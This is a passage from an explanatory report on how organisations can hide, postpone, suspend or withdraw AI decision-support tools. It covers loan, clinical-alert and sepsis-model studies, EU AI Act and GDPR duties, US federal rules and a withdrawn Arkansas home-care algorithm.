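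Those limits also hold only if the 21 texts resemble what clinicians will type. A check that relies on particular words may fail when the text contains misspellings or unusual abbreviations, or is in another language. Two of the developers direct the company that plans to sell Aletheia, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

When the tool refuses to give a dose, the clinician still needs one for the patient. In rural Uganda, one clinical officer may see 80 to 120 patients a day. If she has no reference book within reach, she may guess or ask a chatbot that lacks the same check.

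### Showing only part of the output

An organisation can also withhold some of the detail in an output, which economists call coarsening. For example, a bank might show only whether an applicant's score is above 50%. Because coarsening removes information, it could never improve a perfectly rational person's decisions, but it can help real people who give the tool too little weight.

Suppose a tool estimates a 55% chance that an applicant will repay, and the bank wants to approve anyone above 50%. A loan officer with a slightly bad impression of the application sees 55% and refuses. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she approves, because the score could also be 90% and scores above 50% average more than 55%. But withholding the exact score can hurt applicants with very high scores, since 95% might have overcome a very bad impression where "above 50%" does not.

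Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) with 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average. Each specialist judged 50 real past applications with known outcomes, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The tool's exact estimate | 70% |
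| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% threshold beat the exact estimate by 4 percentage points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The other two thresholds did no better than having no tool, so a bank that picks a cut-off for convenience could lose the exact score's small benefit.

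The tool alone would have been right 82% of the time. It had all the information the specialists had and more, so when they departed from it, they made worse decisions on average. Coarsening helped by getting them to follow it more. That benefit doesn't carry over to a child-welfare hotline, where call workers hear an allegation that the tool doesn't use. The specialists' decisions were also hypothetical.

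Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from past decisions would add another 2.5 points, although they had not tested this. Personal thresholds would apply Bhatt and Sargeant's criterion of user expertise, but they could also lead a bank to give male and female employees different information for the same job, because men gained nearly four times as much from the tool as women did.

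### Choosing between automation, assistance and no tool

An organisation may have too many possible combinations of thresholds, warnings and hidden cases to test them all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring one curve and calculating the best combination from it. The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated estimate of x. They call it a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, it is all the designer needs to know about how people react to the tool.

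They measured it with 1,501 members of the public, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a language model that had no internet access in the experiment, and could look things up themselves. Three points on the curve show how the method works:

| Tool's estimate that the statement is true | Tool alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Better decision-maker |
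|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Tool |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Tool |

If the tool decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy at each estimate is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

In this experiment, that meant automating statements with estimates below 33% or above 69% and giving the rest to people.

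The shape of the curve determines whether those people should see the estimate. Suppose half of a batch has an estimate of 24% and half 81%. People who see the estimates are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% overall. If they know only the batch average of about 52%, the curve implies that they are right about 63% of the time. Showing the estimate helps whenever the curve dips in the middle. Between 33% and 69%, however, the curve is nearly flat, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that hiding the estimate there would reduce accuracy by almost nothing.

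They then tested five policies on new participants:

| Who decides | What people see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The tool when confident, people otherwise | The exact estimate | 74.9% |
| The tool when confident, people otherwise | No estimate for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| People | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People | No estimate for the individual statement | 68.9% |

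Hiding the estimate lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when people received only the uncertain statements, a difference that could be due to chance, and by about 3.5 points when they judged every statement. Without the estimate, they spent nearly four seconds longer on each statement and were still less accurate. Hiding a tool's output can therefore make people spend more time without improving the result.

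The first two policies are unavailable where a person has to make every decision. Among the other three, the exact estimate and the three levels did equally well for the fact-checkers, whereas coarsening the estimate clearly helped the loan specialists. This may be because the fact-checkers, unlike the loan specialists, could find evidence the tool lacked.

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on how the tool words it or which other cases it hides. This was nearly true, though people without individual estimates did 1.6 points better than the curve from the first experiment predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the tool were also easy for them. A bigger obstacle for courts and welfare offices is that measuring V(x) requires the right answer for each past case, which is often unavailable because of selective labels. A curve measured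 on online volunteers also would not apply to caseworkers.

### A first judgement before the output

In the simplest form of postponement, the decision-maker records her own answer, then sees the tool's and makes a final decision. She cannot just copy the tool, and the organisation gets a record of what she would have done without it.

In both direct comparisons in *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, doctors did worse when they had to answer before seeing the tool's output. In the first, 14 radiologists classified 240 knee scans with a simulated tool that was right 80% of the time. They were right 84% of the time when they saw the output at once. When they had to answer first, they were right 76% of the time before seeing the output and 77% after. In the second, 44 medical professionals read 20 heart traces with a tool that was right 70% of the time. Those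 who saw its output at once scored 82%, and those who answered first scored 66%.

People may be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have recorded it. The radiologists agreed with the tool on 68% of scans both before and after they had its help, which suggests the output influenced them very little. But the gap in the heart study is surprisingly large. With 44 people divided into two groups, one group may simply have been better at reading heart traces.

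Overall accuracy can also hide the intended benefit of postponement. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors who answer before seeing its output follow five fewer of its 20 errors but reject 12 more of its right answers. Accuracy falls by seven percentage points, as it did with the knee scans, even though automation bias has declined. If following a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, postponement still reduces total harm.

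In the loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether specialists gave an estimate before seeing the second piece of information, usually the tool's signal, and found no systematic effect on their decisions. Together, the three comparisons give little reason to expect a first judgement to improve accuracy in general. Asking for one also means that people must judge each case twice. Cabitza and colleagues expect this approach to protect doctors' skills better than showing the output immediately, but their studies measured accuracy and did not track skill over time.

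They also examined a design in which doctors never see the output. One doctor answers, and if the tool disagrees, a second doctor decides without knowing about the disagreement. Suppose each doctor is right 76% of the time and the tool 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases:

- the first doctor and the tool are both right in 60.8;
- the tool alone is right in 19.2, and the second doctor gets 14.6 of these right;
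- the first doctor alone is right in 15.2, and the second doctor gets 11.6 of these right.

That makes 87 correct decisions. Cabitza and colleagues got the same figure for the knee scans by combining the doctors' recorded first answers, and this design also scored highest for X-rays and endoscopy. On the heart traces, unaided readers were right only 54% of the time and the design reached 63%, which was below the tool alone. For endoscopy, the formula predicted 89% but the recorded answers gave 85%, perhaps because doctors tend to find the same cases difficult. No second doctor worked under this arrangement, and one who realised that she saw only disputed cases might answer differently, as people did when told that a tool had deferred to them.

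### Waiting for another measurement

Sometimes the decision-maker needs another fact before a recommendation is useful. Aletheia therefore works in three stages. It first suggests questions to ask, then tests to order, and offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the test results. This limits the harm from its poorly calibrated probabilities, but only if it recommends the right tests. It was least accurate at recommending tests, at 20%, although the scoring counted clinically acceptable alternatives as failures. The first stage also shows possible diagnoses, marked as not yet a basis for action, so the clinician may already favour one when the results arrive.

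Doctors often postpone a decision even when the software has not allowed for it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary-care clinics. The alert proposed starting a drug or changing its dose, and the doctor had to accept, choose a reminder at the next visit, or override it with a reason. Doctors overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, or about 60%.

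| Doctor's response | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Override: will review the chart | 188 |
| Override: will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Override: will order a different dose | 11 |
| Override: other | 81 |
| Remind me at the next visit | 182 |

In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor named something to do before following the recommendation. Blood pressure varies, so one high reading may be a poor reason to prescribe a drug. The alert also appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, which was often too early to act on it. One doctor wrote "Never met him yet" in the comment box. Most of these doctors had not yet decided against the recommendation, although the log recorded their responses as overrides.

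Some doctors did act later. Patients whose doctors saw the alert received treatment in line with its advice more often than patients in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), although doctors signed only about a third of the orders they started from the alert. The override rate alone would have understated the alert's effect.

However, a stated intention to wait does not prove good care. In the Harvard practices with drug-interaction alerts, the records contained no evidence of most of the monitoring that prescribers promised. "Remind me" was also the only way to dismiss the kidney alert without giving a reason, and in 18 of the 182 cases the doctor postponed the alert again. Software could distinguish waiting from avoidance by prompting for the second blood pressure reading and showing the recommendation once someone enters it. The log would then record which doctors rejected the advice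 and which never took the reading.

### Who chooses what staff can see

Withholding a tool's output gives a manager power that a caseworker would otherwise have. A caseworker who ignores a score judges one claim, but a manager who hides scores judges a whole class of claims, or the caseworker herself. Bhatt and Sargeant would let an organisation require staff who overestimate their expertise to use a tool, and take it away from staff who underestimate theirs. They also warn that managers' motives can differ from the organisation's. A manager with a savings target could hide the tool's output for pensioners' claims, where it usually finds nothing wrong, and so remove evidence in the claimants' favour.

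This is a good objection to letting managers choose freely, but a weaker one to withholding itself. A caseworker without a recommendation still makes the decision, and nobody can blame her for departing from advice she never saw. Her authority over the individual claim may even grow. Forcing her to use the tool cannot be defended this way. Managers already shape what she sees whenever they set a threshold or turn a score into a coloured band, so showing the "normal" output is not neutral.

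Dreyfuss and Hoong offered the loan specialists a choice, and 69 wanted the exact estimate, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no tool at all. When asked to pick a threshold for the yes-or-no signal, many chose one above 50%, although specialists had done worse with the 70% threshold. Following these preferences would probably have reduced the bank's accuracy somewhat.

A manager who wants to hide a tool's output should have to show, on cases with known outcomes, that staff decide better without it. If barring access to the output would treat colleagues unequally, Bhatt and Sargeant suggest a warning instead. The office could also let a caseworker see the hidden score after her decision on a claim is final. If the hidden scores were repeatedly right where she had been wrong, she would have evidence to challenge the rule that hid them.

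## Suspending or withdrawing a whole system

If a tool goes wrong for one known class of cases, hiding its output for that class may be enough. If it goes wrong everywhere, or nobody can tell which cases are affected, the organisation has to switch the whole tool off, temporarily (suspension) or permanently (withdrawal).

Suspending a system and withdrawing it look the same to staff on the first day, but they require different things of the organisation afterwards. A suspension needs a fallback, so that somebody decides the cases that keep arriving, and conditions for switching the tool back on. A withdrawal needs a permanent replacement and a decision about the cases the tool has already influenced. Without restart conditions, a suspended tool may stay off for years although nobody decided to withdraw it, or it may be switched back on when complaints subside, even though the fault hasn't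 been fixed.

### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital suspended the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The model, made by the software company Epic Systems, looks for patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, its score runs from 0 to 100 and represents the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. The hospital's alerts start at a score of 6. If the score is calibrated, a threshold that low makes sense only when missing a case does about 16 times as much harm as checking a patient needlessly (94/6).

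As COVID-19 patients filled the wards, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues also calculated how many alerts the model's scores would produce at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

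| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from cancelled operations, which removed healthier patients from the wards. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the rise comes from 410 extra alerts a day.

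It is less clear whether those extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts at Michigan spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a tool and the data it processes in use. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis found in the model's training data. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they did not test the model's accuracy and the remaining patients were sicker, so many alerts could have been right.

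The pause is defensible whether or not the alerts were accurate. Even accurate alerts don't help if nurses have no time to respond, and the hospital's response may have assumed bacterial sepsis, which is treated differently from COVID-19.

The hospital also had fairly little to lose by pausing the alerts. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who chairs the hospital's committee on clinical AI, puts the chance that a patient with an alert has sepsis at 12%, so staff have to check eight patients to find one case. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model detected only 33% of cases in an independent test. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would therefore flag 33, along with about 242 patients without it. Pausing the alerts loses at most those 33 correct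 warnings, and fewer if clinicians had already spotted some of the patients.

Switching off another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, would do more harm. The same review describes a study in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the system's alert within three hours. Clinicians may have responded faster to the patients they could help most, which would exaggerate the effect. But if even a third of the effect is real, a hospital that suspends the system needs another way to find patients with sepsis quickly.

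Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, write that his committee decided to "decommission" the model, which sounds like a withdrawal. But when Wong and colleagues' study came out in November 2021, Singh told Piatek that the hospital used a threshold of 6, so the alerts had probably returned. The decision to stop is well documented, but none of these accounts explains when or why the alerts returned, or how staff looked for sepsis in the meantime, so other hospitals can learn little from them about restarting.

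### The steps of a suspension

A suspension begins when someone notices a problem. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, observe that hospitals have long relied on complaints from a tool's users. This adds work for busy clinicians and may expose patients to bad predictions before anyone objects. Davis and colleagues would rely first on software that monitors the tool's inputs and accuracy, and on a team that watches for coming changes, such as a new diagnostic code or a software update, with complaints as a last resort.

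Complaints still catch problems that the other methods miss. A tool can remain accurate while its alerts start to arrive too late to be useful, and only the staff will notice. Alert volume is also quicker to measure than accuracy, because a hospital can count alerts the same day but may wait weeks to learn which patients had sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues want reporting to be easy and clinicians who report a concern to hear back.

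Next, someone with the authority has to switch the tool off. At Michigan this was the committee, but a committee may not meet until next week, so it makes sense to let one senior person on duty stop a tool and have a committee decide whether to restart it. If the duty manager stops a sound tool by mistake, the committee can reverse this the next day, but if one person could restart a tool, they might do so because they were short of staff. The organisation also needs to be able to stop the tool in practice. If it runs on the vendor's computers, a manager with the authority to stop it may have no way to do so unless the contract provides one.

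The cases then go to the fallback, which needs enough staff. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 claims a week and has 200 hours of caseworkers' time. With a tool that summarises and scores each claim, a decision takes 10 minutes and the office needs 167 hours. Without it, a decision takes 25 minutes, so staff can decide only 480 claims a week, leaving 520. After a four-week suspension, 2,080 claims are waiting. Once the tool is back, the office can decide 1,200 claims a week, so the backlog shrinks by only 200 a week and takes more than ten weeks to clear.

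The office can avoid this backlog with a fallback that has lower standards where little is at stake. If 600 of the 1,000 claims are small, the office could pay them without a check and spend 167 hours on the other 400. If 5% of the small claims are each €100 too high, this costs €3,000 a week. The office should choose such a rule in advance, because during a suspension it is easiest to let claimants wait.

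During the suspension, the office has to record the time of the stop and the reason for it. It also needs a list of open cases in which staff had already seen the tool's output, because they may still remember it when they decide those cases. To identify which past decisions to review, the office needs an estimate of when the fault began, which is usually before the day someone noticed it.

While the tool is suspended, it can keep producing hidden scores. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and it suits a restart equally well. The office can compare the scores with what investigators find, without exposing any claimant to the tool's mistakes. Davis and colleagues warn that developers cannot correct for some changes until they have enough data from the new conditions. If they need 400 checked claims and the office checks 50 a month,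 collecting the data takes eight months.

The office could reasonably restart the tool once someone has found the cause, the corrected tool has passed a test on recent claims, and staff have time to act on its output. The suspension order should also have an end date. If the tool has not met the conditions by then, managers have to choose openly between extending the suspension and withdrawing the tool.

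### Whether people can take over

Suspending or withdrawing a system assumes that people can do the work without it, but sometimes the organisation no longer employs them. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists revealed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association then took the chatbot down. Although Tessa was not a decision-support system, an agency that cuts caseworkers because such a system has made them faster will have the same difficulty if it needs to withdraw the system.

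An office also loses skills as staff leave. If 20% of caseworkers leave every year, only a third of those who worked before the tool arrived are still there after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Suppose that, without the tool, these caseworkers make errors in 12% of claims and those who have always had it make errors in 25%. The office's unaided error rate would then be about 21%. A manager who relies on the old figure of 12% would suspend a faulty tool that errs in 18% of claims, and the error rate would rise to 21%.

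This would be true even if no individual had lost any skill. People may also get worse at a task they no longer practise, but that is harder to establish. Finlayson and colleagues mention a system for reading mammograms that radiologists relied on too much, which made them less likely to detect disease. That is evidence of automation bias while the system was running, but it doesn't show that they would have read mammograms worse after it was switched off.

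Comparing unaided decisions from before and after a tool's introduction could mislead, because cases can get harder over time and the caseworkers may change. A better test would be to have randomly chosen caseworkers work without the tool for six months, then have all caseworkers decide the same claims without it. If those who had used the tool did worse, the likely reason would be loss of practice.

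The evidence that people can take over from a system comes from staff who had kept their skills. Call workers at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline noticed many families whose scores were too low, but many of these workers had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed, so their success is weak evidence about colleagues who started later. In the western US county where only morning teams could see a risk score, afternoon teams kept deciding without one, so the county had staff who practised this every day and could take over if the score was withdrawn.

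An office can get a similar benefit by sending a random 10% of claims to caseworkers without the tool's output. In the welfare office, this would take 25 extra hours a week (100 claims at 15 extra minutes each), which is within the 33 hours it has to spare. The office would also learn how often its caseworkers currently make errors without the tool, so it could judge whether a suspension would do more good than harm.

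### Duties to switch off under the AI Act

Michigan's committee was free to leave the alerts on, but the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use in some circumstances. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version that predates the amendments of July 2026, requires a deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk, it must suspend use and, "without undue delay", inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules.

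The European Commission's *Article 79* defines "risk" to include risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a welfare tool that wrongly targets one ethnic group could trigger the duty without injuring anyone. The duty applies as soon as the deployer has reason to think that use may create a risk, even without proof of a fault. A hospital whose nurses were missing sick patients because they received too many alerts would arguably have such a reason, even if every alert were accurate.

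The duty covers only the first steps of a suspension. Article 26 does not require a fallback or set conditions for resuming use. The duty also concerns risks from using the system as instructed. If caseworkers cause the problem by ignoring the instructions, the deployer's duty under paragraph 1 is to make them follow them, which may not involve switching anything off.

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets a different duty for providers. A provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". (In EU usage, "withdraw" means to stop further supply.) The provider must then tell the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, working with the deployer who reported it, if there is one.

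Under these duties, a problem found by one organisation can lead to a warning for the others. Suppose a welfare office finds that its tool treats part-time earnings as undeclared income. The office suspends the tool and reports the problem, which the provider traces to a data error that breaches the Act. The provider must then act for every office that bought the tool, including those whose caseworkers had not noticed the problem.

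The provider may deny that there is a breach. Under Article 79, the market surveillance authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the authority finds a breach, it sets a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If this isn't done in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system on the national market. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object.

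None of this yet binds the users and makers of high-risk tools. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 20 and 26 apply from the same dates as Article 14, the first in December 2027. Article 79 seems to have applied since August 2026, but until the high-risk requirements start, an authority will find few rules that a welfare tool could break.

### A deadline for American agencies

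In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which set requirements for US federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. These are roughly the uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, agencies had until early April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop the uses. They had to test each tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its users. They also had to give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

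Agencies decide which of their own tools are high-impact. The memorandum presumes that some are, such as medical devices and biometric identification, but officials may decide that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition if they keep track of such decisions. FedScoop reports that high-impact uses make up 59% of the 2025 inventory at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. At the Department of Health and Human Services, two of nearly 450 uses are high-impact.

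Neither of those two tools was in use yet, so the deadline could not have forced the health department to switch off any running tool in its inventory. One tool that did not receive the label searches notices about parents separated from their children at the border. The previous year's inventory classed it as safety-impacting under the Biden administration's version of the rules. The department now reasons that the tool only extracts data from documents and is not a principal basis for decisions.

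That may be correct. A tool that copies names from a form into a database does have less influence than one that recommends where a child should live. But if it misses a parent's name, a caseworker may never look for that parent, and the decision will still appear to be hers alone. FedScoop found no evidence that the department had misclassified anything. Its article came out before the deadline, so it can't show how many tools other agencies gave up. It does show a weakness in the rule, which is that an agency can avoid the work of bringing a tool into compliance by deciding that the tool is not high-impact.

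### Forty campaigns to abandon a system

Most organisations that withdraw a tool have no such deadline, and many act only after public criticism. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) used news reports, court papers and other public documents to put together timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, from predictive policing to chatbots. In 24 of the campaigns, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use.

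They found six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

- Discovery: people learn that the system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh's police experimented with predictive software for more than a year before a report made it public.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home-care nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate what a proposed tool would do to their care.
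- Dissemination: critics reach a wider audience, through the press, social media or protests.
- Dialogue: the organisation responds. An executive at the eating disorders association accused one of Tessa's critics of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it.
- Decision: the organisation repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
- Death: the organisation moves to something else, and people who suffered harm may seek redress.

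Calling a system's withdrawal its "death" is sometimes an exaggeration. After Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and stayed in business. SoundThinking acquired Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023. One police force's decision to withdraw a tool doesn't bind others, and the United States has no equivalent of Article 20 requiring the vendor to tell its other customers.

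Johnson and colleagues also compared fast and slow cases and identified seven factors. Consumer products were dropped more quickly than tools that governments used on people, because consumers knew there was an algorithm and could complain about it or leave. Secrecy delayed many campaigns by months or years. Access for outside testers sped up withdrawal, as did press coverage. Oregon, for example, halted a four-year-old child-welfare pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story. A clearly stated purpose gave critics something to argue against. A new law that banned a type of tool worked faster than a lawsuit under older laws. A stand-alone chatbot was much easier to drop than a tool on which other procedures depended.

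The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases with enough public documents to construct a timeline, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. This selection may also exaggerate the importance of publicity, since an agency that quietly drops a tool after an internal complaint would not be in the sample. Few organisations explained publicly why they had abandoned a system, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had further reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. Dependence is easier to accept as a factor, because an agency that relies on a tool to allocate care can't stop allocating care.

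### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas introduced an algorithm called RUGs to decide how many hours of home care people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Many disabled people lost a large part of their hours. When they asked why, nobody in the state could explain the cuts. One disabled person wrote to officials asking them to turn the system off and go back to assessments by people.

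The people who requested this withdrawal already had a replacement in mind, and it took three years for the request to succeed. State officials resisted, but those affected worked with legal advocates and attracted press attention, and a state court eventually ruled the system unlawful. An individual override could not have solved the problem, because nobody knew which facts had produced the figure of 20 hours, and without them nobody could argue that it was wrong for a particular person.

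The state was not ready for the ruling, and officials had to quickly develop a new way of allocating care, including training people to make assessments. An agency in this position has a strong practical argument for keeping an unlawful system a little longer, because disabled people would otherwise have to wait for care. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement while the system is still running.

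The legal route is also expensive. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. A single claimant who has lost ten hours of care a week could not pay for that.

### Decisions made before the switch-off

Switching off a tool prevents it from causing new mistakes, but the mistaken decisions it has already led to stay in force. If a caseworker stopped a payment because of the tool, that decision remains valid until someone changes it, because in law the office made it.

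The harm can be larger after the withdrawal than before it. Suppose a tool leads the welfare office to wrongly stop payments to 20 more claimants every month, and each of them loses €300 a month. By the end of the first year, 240 people have lost €468,000 in total. The office then withdraws the tool without reopening any of these cases. Over the next year, the same people lose another €864,000.

Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation had used the system before abandoning it, the organisation did not reconsider earlier decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not look again at applicants whom software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen child-welfare investigations it had closed.

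Arkansas had to pay a settlement of $460,000 to three plaintiffs, an average of about $153,000 each. interRAI, the organisation that had developed the algorithm, paid none of it. Hundreds of other people with similar cuts received no compensation. Paying 300 of them the same average amount would have cost $46 million, though the plaintiffs' cuts may have been unusually severe.

A few organisations did more than suspend or withdraw a system. Idaho's settlement guaranteed people their original care budgets. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. After protests in the United Kingdom, exam boards replaced all the school-leaving grades that an algorithm had set in 2020 with grades based on teachers' assessments.

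Unlike most organisations, the exam boards already had an alternative decision for each case, because teachers had assessed every pupil. The welfare office would have to make new decisions. If it stopped 2,400 payments in that year and doesn't know which 240 were wrong, reviewing all of them at 25 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or five weeks of the entire team's time. Restoring every payment immediately would end the wrongful losses of €72,000 a month, but the office would also pay €648,000 a month to people who were not entitled to it. If half the decisions had been wrong, the two amounts would be equal, and restoring all the payments before reviewing them would be much easier to defend.

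An office that suspends or withdraws a system has to find the affected cases. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An office that kept logs only for the minimum period and withdrew a tool after three years could use them to trace about a sixth of its decisions. For the rest, it would have to rely on caseworkers' notes in the files, which may not mention the tool.

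Restoring a payment does not remove the tool's output from other records. A claimant's file may still contain the entry "investigated for suspected fraud", and the next caseworker may take it as a reason for suspicion. If the office later trains a new tool on its past decisions, the training data will include the old mistakes, and the new tool can reproduce them. A full repair therefore includes correcting the files and removing the affected decisions from any training data.

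## Refusal by the person who is assessed

A claimant who distrusts the welfare office's tool cannot switch it off, and a campaign or court case to end its use may take years. An opt-out would at least let her have a caseworker decide her own case without the tool.

A caseworker can override a recommendation after comparing it with the file, but a claimant normally has to opt out before the tool scores her claim, because a caseworker who has seen a score can't forget it. She therefore can't opt out only when the tool is wrong. She can only guess which process will treat her better, or object to the tool regardless of what it would recommend.

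A claimant may fare better under the less accurate process. Suppose the tool gets 90% of claims right and caseworkers get 85% right, but the tool rejects 8% of valid claims and caseworkers reject only 4%. A claimant who knows her claim is valid halves her risk of wrongful rejection by opting out. The caseworkers' extra errors are payments to people who aren't entitled to them, and the office bears that cost.

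### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, rather than as an opt-out. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Of these exceptions, only consent lets the person refuse the tool and still ask for the service.

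The court set out this reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have held either company to Article 22, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

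A tool that only produces scores can therefore come under Article 22, even though someone else makes the final decision. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". In that case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank whose staff approve 40 of every 100 low-scoring applicants after reading their files could more plausibly argue that the score doesn't decide the outcome.

The EU may soon amend the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposal would replace the prohibition with a weaker structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise by the member states that appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, explains a later compromise that also keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception. An automated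 decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online lender could then rely on the exception even if it had staff who could read applications, and an applicant who wanted a person to decide from the start would have a weaker case.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position may differ from the April draft. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides adopt a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

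### Weaker and narrower rights in the UK and California

The UK has moved further from a right to refuse. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban on significant automated decisions with permission to make them, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British loan applicant can therefore usually demand human intervention after a tool has rejected her, but she can't refuse its use beforehand.

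Regulations under California's consumer privacy law let people opt out when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover only businesses, so a claimant at a state welfare office cannot opt out under them.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring, admission and work-allocation tools are also exempt if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

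Businesses are likely to find the appeal exception attractive. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 100 of them would rather have a person decide, and the tool rejects 300. With an opt-out, staff must decide 100 applications from scratch, whereas with an appeal they review only 60 rejections if one in five rejected applicants challenges the decision. An appeal may satisfy an applicant who only wants a fair result, but it doesn't help one who objects to being judged by a machine, because the tool has already assessed her before she can appeal.

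### What counts as meaningful human involvement

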